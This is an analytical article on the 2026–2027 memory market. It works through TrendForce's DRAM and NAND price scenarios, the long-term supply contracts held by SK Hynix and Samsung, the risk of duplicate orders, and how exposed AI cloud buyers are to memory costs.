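In July 2026, TrendForce expected DRAM prices to keep rising in 2027. It became less optimistic in November and published three updates in ten days. On 18 November it forecast price increases for each quarter of 2027, as EconoTimes reported. The table compounds these increases, setting the fourth-quarter 2026 price at 100.

| Quarter of 2027 | Forecast change | Price at the low end | Price at the high end |
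|---|---|---|---|
| First | +5–10% | 105 | 110 |
| Second | +3–8% | 108 | 119 |
| Third | 0–5% | 108 | 125 |
| Fourth | 0–5% | 108 | 131 |

Conventional DRAM would therefore cost about 8–31% more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. DRAM that cost $100 at the end of 2025 would cost roughly $410–$570 at the end of 2027, and most of that increase has already happened.

On 25 November, TrendForce lowered its forecast for DRAM revenue in 2027 to $1.15 trillion, still 69% more than in 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *Cuts to Chinese CSP Demand Expecting to Slow Memory Industry Revenue Growth*. The 69% makes 2027 look like another year of rapid growth, but it compares full-year totals. TrendForce's figures imply revenue of about $680 billion in 2026, of which about $235 billion would come in the fourth quarter alone. Four quarters at that level would bring in $940 billion, so the forecast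 is only about 22% above the rate the industry had already reached:

1,150 / (4 × 235) = 1.22

Two days later TrendForce published its two scenarios. すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives a detailed account of both.

| | Base scenario | Pessimistic scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Growth in server shipments slows in 2028 | Growth in server shipments may slow as early as 2027 |
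| Buyers' behavior | Purchasing slows slightly | Server makers cut purchases further, and companies along the supply chain run down their stocks |
| Other pressures | Memory makers keep adding capacity and moving to newer generations | Smaller AI cloud companies cut investment or merge; the US tightens export controls |
| Conventional DRAM prices in 2027 | Rise more slowly, possibly flat in the second half | Begin to fall in the fourth quarter |
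| Conventional DRAM prices in 2028 | Begin to fall in the first quarter | Fall more steeply |

The scenarios differ by only one quarter in when prices first fall. They differ more in how far prices drop afterwards, but すまほん!! reports no percentages for 2028. TrendForce also appears not to have offered a scenario in which prices keep rising through 2028, which could happen if Samsung and SK Hynix are right.

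TrendForce gave three reasons buyers had become more cautious since early October. The US midterm elections could slow data center construction. NVIDIA might change how it helps finance neoclouds, which are smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI computing. And new US rules restrict the supply of advanced AI chips to data centers that provide substantial computing power to Chinese companies.

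The pessimistic scenario depends heavily on stocks, because buyers can cut orders much faster than they cut their use of memory. Suppose server makers hold six weeks' worth of memory and decide that four is enough. Even if they build the same number of servers, they can buy two weeks' worth less memory than they use, which reduces their purchases by about 15% in a 13-week quarter.

Even if prices begin to fall in early 2028, memory will remain expensive by earlier standards for a long time. Four quarterly drops of 10% would lower the $410–$570 price to about $270–$375, still well over twice the price at the end of 2025. Phone and PC makers that wait until 2028 may therefore pay less than in 2027, but still far too much to bring back their cheapest models.

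### Why NAND flash prices are turning first

TrendForce expects NAND flash contract prices to start falling about a year before DRAM prices do. It forecasts a drop of 0–5% in the first quarter of 2027 and falling prices for every type of NAND flash from the second quarter. By early November, after about 18 months of increases, NAND flash suppliers were saying they could not raise prices further (Han (2026), in *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26*).

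In the fourth quarter of 2026, Chinese cloud providers cut their 2027 orders for server DRAM and solid-state drives. They first cut the DRAM that their long-term agreements did not cover, and North American cloud providers quickly bought that supply. Around the middle of the quarter, the Chinese companies cut their drive orders. North American companies ordered more drives too, but not enough to make up for those cuts.

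The Chinese companies were worried about getting enough GPUs. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) points out that a cloud operator without the GPUs for its next installation has good reason to delay the drives for it.

The difference between the two markets probably comes mainly from supply. NAND flash makers have no product like HBM taking up their wafers. They are also fitting more data on each wafer by stacking more layers of memory cells and by storing four bits in each cell instead of three, which increases a cell's capacity by a third.

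TrendForce expects the supply of NAND flash, measured in bits, to grow by 25–30% in 2027, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*. SK Hynix expected demand to grow by a percentage in the high teens, 董 reports. If both are right, supply will grow about 5–11% more than demand:

1.25 / 1.19 = 1.05 and 1.30 / 1.17 = 1.11

SK Hynix makes NAND flash and has an incentive to present demand favorably, so its lower number makes the forecast of a surplus more convincing. PC and phone makers could add to the surplus by putting less storage in each device to control costs. 권 reports that YMTC, the large Chinese maker, had also become more flexible in price negotiations by late November.

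The revenue forecast implies a steeper fall in prices than the 0–5% for the first quarter. TrendForce expects NAND flash revenue to grow 29% in 2027, to $419.3 billion, about as fast as supply, so the average price for the year would be close to the 2026 average. But prices climbed throughout 2026, and TrendForce's forecasts put the fourth-quarter price some 25–30% above that year's average. Prices in 2027 would therefore have to average about a fifth below their level in the fourth quarter of 2026, and be lower still by December. This estimate is rough because revenue also depends on which products customers choose.

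Cheaper NAND flash will help makers of solid-state drives first. It will help phone and PC makers less, because they also buy DRAM, whose price TrendForce expects to keep rising for at least another two quarters.

### What long-term agreements contain

By October, SK Hynix had signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers, including the biggest cloud providers. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권 and 박, 2026) reports that the agreements usually run for five years and that some customers have asked for longer. The agreements cover more than half of SK Hynix's production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Prices follow the market within a range agreed in advance, and customers pay deposits to guarantee that they will place their orders.

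Samsung had completed long-term memory contracts with ten large customers and was negotiating with ten more, including phone, car and network equipment companies (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*). Its target is 60–70% of capacity by 2030.

SK Hynix also said its DRAM and HBM output was effectively sold out through 2029, but it counted both signed contracts and volume still under discussion (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"*). The company said the discussions were based on specific purchase plans and would very probably lead to sales. However, up to half of its output for 2027 and 2028 was not yet under long-term contract, and it gave no percentage for 2029.

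Suppose a cloud provider signs a contract with a price range of $8 to $14 per gigabyte. If the market price rises to $18, the provider pays $14 and saves $4 per gigabyte. If the market price falls to $5, it still pays $8, and a competitor without a contract can buy the same memory for almost 40% less.

The provider's incentive to keep the contract then depends heavily on the size of the deposit. If it still has to buy 200 million gigabytes, buying them under the contract costs $600 million more than on the open market. If leaving the contract means losing a $150 million deposit and nothing else, the provider would save $450 million by leaving. SK Hynix and its customers have not published their price ranges, deposits or penalties, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly these agreements bind the parties.

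In September, Micron reported $12.9 billion in long-term liabilities to customers, equal to about three weeks of its revenue at the time. Micron may also hold shorter-term deposits, but three weeks' revenue would give it limited protection if a customer abandoned a contract with several years left.

Chinese cloud providers cut the DRAM orders that their long-term agreements did not cover, as a memory maker would hope. But this was a mild first test of the agreements, because prices were still rising and breaking a contract would have gained the providers little.

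### Whether contracts can end boom and glut

Memory makers have gone through repeated booms and slumps because the factories they order in a boom often open at the same time, just as buyers have enough memory. Kwak told investors that long-term contracts were changing the structure of the business and would make it grow differently than in the past. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, accepts that the old pattern is giving way, but only "for now". In June, TechInsights also thought the contracts might make the market less volatile.

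The last memory slump began when customers, who had built up large stocks during the pandemic boom, stopped buying as their own sales weakened. By the end of 2022, memory sales had dropped by almost a third, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron team up to block memory hoarding* (2026), and makers cut production through 2023.

The table shows how a similar slump would affect a maker with sales of 100, half of them under long-term contracts, if its open-market sales fell by a third.

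| Situation | Sales after the slump |
|---|---|
| No long-term contracts | 67 |
| Half under contract, and every customer pays the old price | 83 |
| Half under contract, but a quarter of those customers cannot pay | 79 |
| Half under contract, and the price falls to a minimum 20% lower | 73 |

If every customer keeps paying the old price, contracts halve the damage. The third row looks nearly as good only because it assumes that the maker can resell the unwanted memory at the slump price. Reselling it would add 12.5 units to the 50 the maker was already selling on the open market, a 25% increase that would push the price down further for every seller.

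Long-term contracts concentrate the market's swings on the buyers and sellers outside them. If 60% of supply goes to customers with fixed volumes and total demand falls by 10%, the whole drop occurs in the other 40% of the market, where demand falls by a quarter. The same thing happens in reverse during a shortage. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, reported in September that the growing number of agreements would worsen the imbalance in 2027.

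Memory makers overbuilt in the past mostly because they misjudged demand, and long-term agreements could help by giving them better information. Opening new factories in stages, as SK Hynix plans to do, could also help. But most of the large customers are basing their forecasts on the growth of AI. If AI grows more slowly than they expect, they will all have overestimated demand, and memory makers will have built too many factories.

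High profits make overbuilding more tempting. TechInsights expected Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to generate about $300 billion of free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, around 65% more than in the previous ten years combined. Each company can afford to expand on its own, and each has reason to fear that a competitor will take its customers if it doesn't. Long-term agreements will probably make the next slump milder for the companies that hold them, but there is little reason to think they will prevent one.

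### Duplicate orders and the risk that buyers run out of money

Much of the evidence for a long shortage comes from what customers say they want. In answer to questions about HBM, SK Hynix said in October that requests were more than double what it could supply. Some headlines applied this to all memory. Requests can reach double the supply even when the real gap is small. For example, if customers need 110 units, makers can supply 100, and every customer orders twice what it needs, orders will total 220. Once supply improves, customers can cancel half of those orders without using any less memory.

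Some customers also plan to manage with less memory by using HBM stacks with eight layers of chips instead of 12, so that they can equip more accelerators from a limited supply. If each new chip holds a third more data, an eight-layer stack will store about 89% as much as the old 12-layer one. SK Hynix presented this change as proof of strong demand, but it also reduces the amount of memory in each accelerator, and some customers may keep using the smaller stacks after supply improves.

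To limit false demand, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were asking buyers in January to name their end customers and order volumes, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026). If buyers answer honestly, two suppliers are less likely to both count demand from the same server. Deposits are a stronger check because they make unnecessary orders expensive.

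In *Straight Answers*, written for a chip distributor, Klein (2026) rejects the comparison with 2022. Klein argues that consumers drove that boom, while the large American cloud providers are now installing the memory they buy. Klein says these providers were receiving only 50–70% of what they needed, held as little as six weeks' stock and had not reduced any orders even after prices more than tripled. A distributor profits when customers hurry to buy, but Klein's account fits what happened in the autumn, when North American companies took the DRAM that Chinese providers had given up. The Chinese cuts, however, show that not all cloud demand is so firm.

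Customers who really need memory may still be unable to pay for it. An AI company has to buy memory and accelerators months before its data center earns anything, and each month of delay ties up more money. In November, Elon Musk warned that delays in starting data centers could leave the AI industry needing hundreds of billions of dollars in extra working capital, 권 reports.

Kim Yong-kwan, who heads strategy for Samsung's chip division, told a conference on 18 November that neoclouds made up only about 8% of the market, so financial trouble at some of them was unlikely to threaten the growth of AI as a whole. But the memory shortage may be no larger than that. Sigmaintell estimated a shortfall of only 5–6%, and the growth rates in the Nikkei report imply one of about 8% by the end of 2027. On those estimates, if Kim's 8% refers to purchases of memory and all neoclouds stopped buying, supply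 could roughly match demand. A partial cut is much more likely, and larger companies would buy some of the memory that neoclouds gave up.

The big cloud providers have far more money, but they are spending a growing share of it on memory. Deloitte expected them to spend about 30% of their data center investment on memory in 2026 and, according to GamesBeat, 36% in 2027. TrendForce put memory's share of their capital spending much higher, at 47% in 2026 and 68% in 2027. They could keep paying for some time if Deloitte's figures are right, but if TrendForce's are, they would have to cut back on other equipment or buy less memory. High prices would then help end the shortage by reducing demand.

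SK Hynix answers doubts about demand by citing the cloud providers' plans. It expected their capital spending to grow by more than 60% in 2027 and their secured electrical capacity to more than double. Those plans are good evidence of what the companies intend, but plans can change faster than factories can. Deloitte's forecast for the same companies' spending in 2026 was more than double what they had planned in January, and future revisions could be downward.

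SK Hynix's shares rose almost 11% on the day of its October results, 董 reports. Samsung's shares fell a day later despite a record profit, as investors questioned how long the boom would last, according to The Irish Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening* (2026). That month SK Hynix also stopped considering a stock market listing for Solidigm, its solid-state drive business. Kwak cited volatile financial markets and falling share prices among chip companies.
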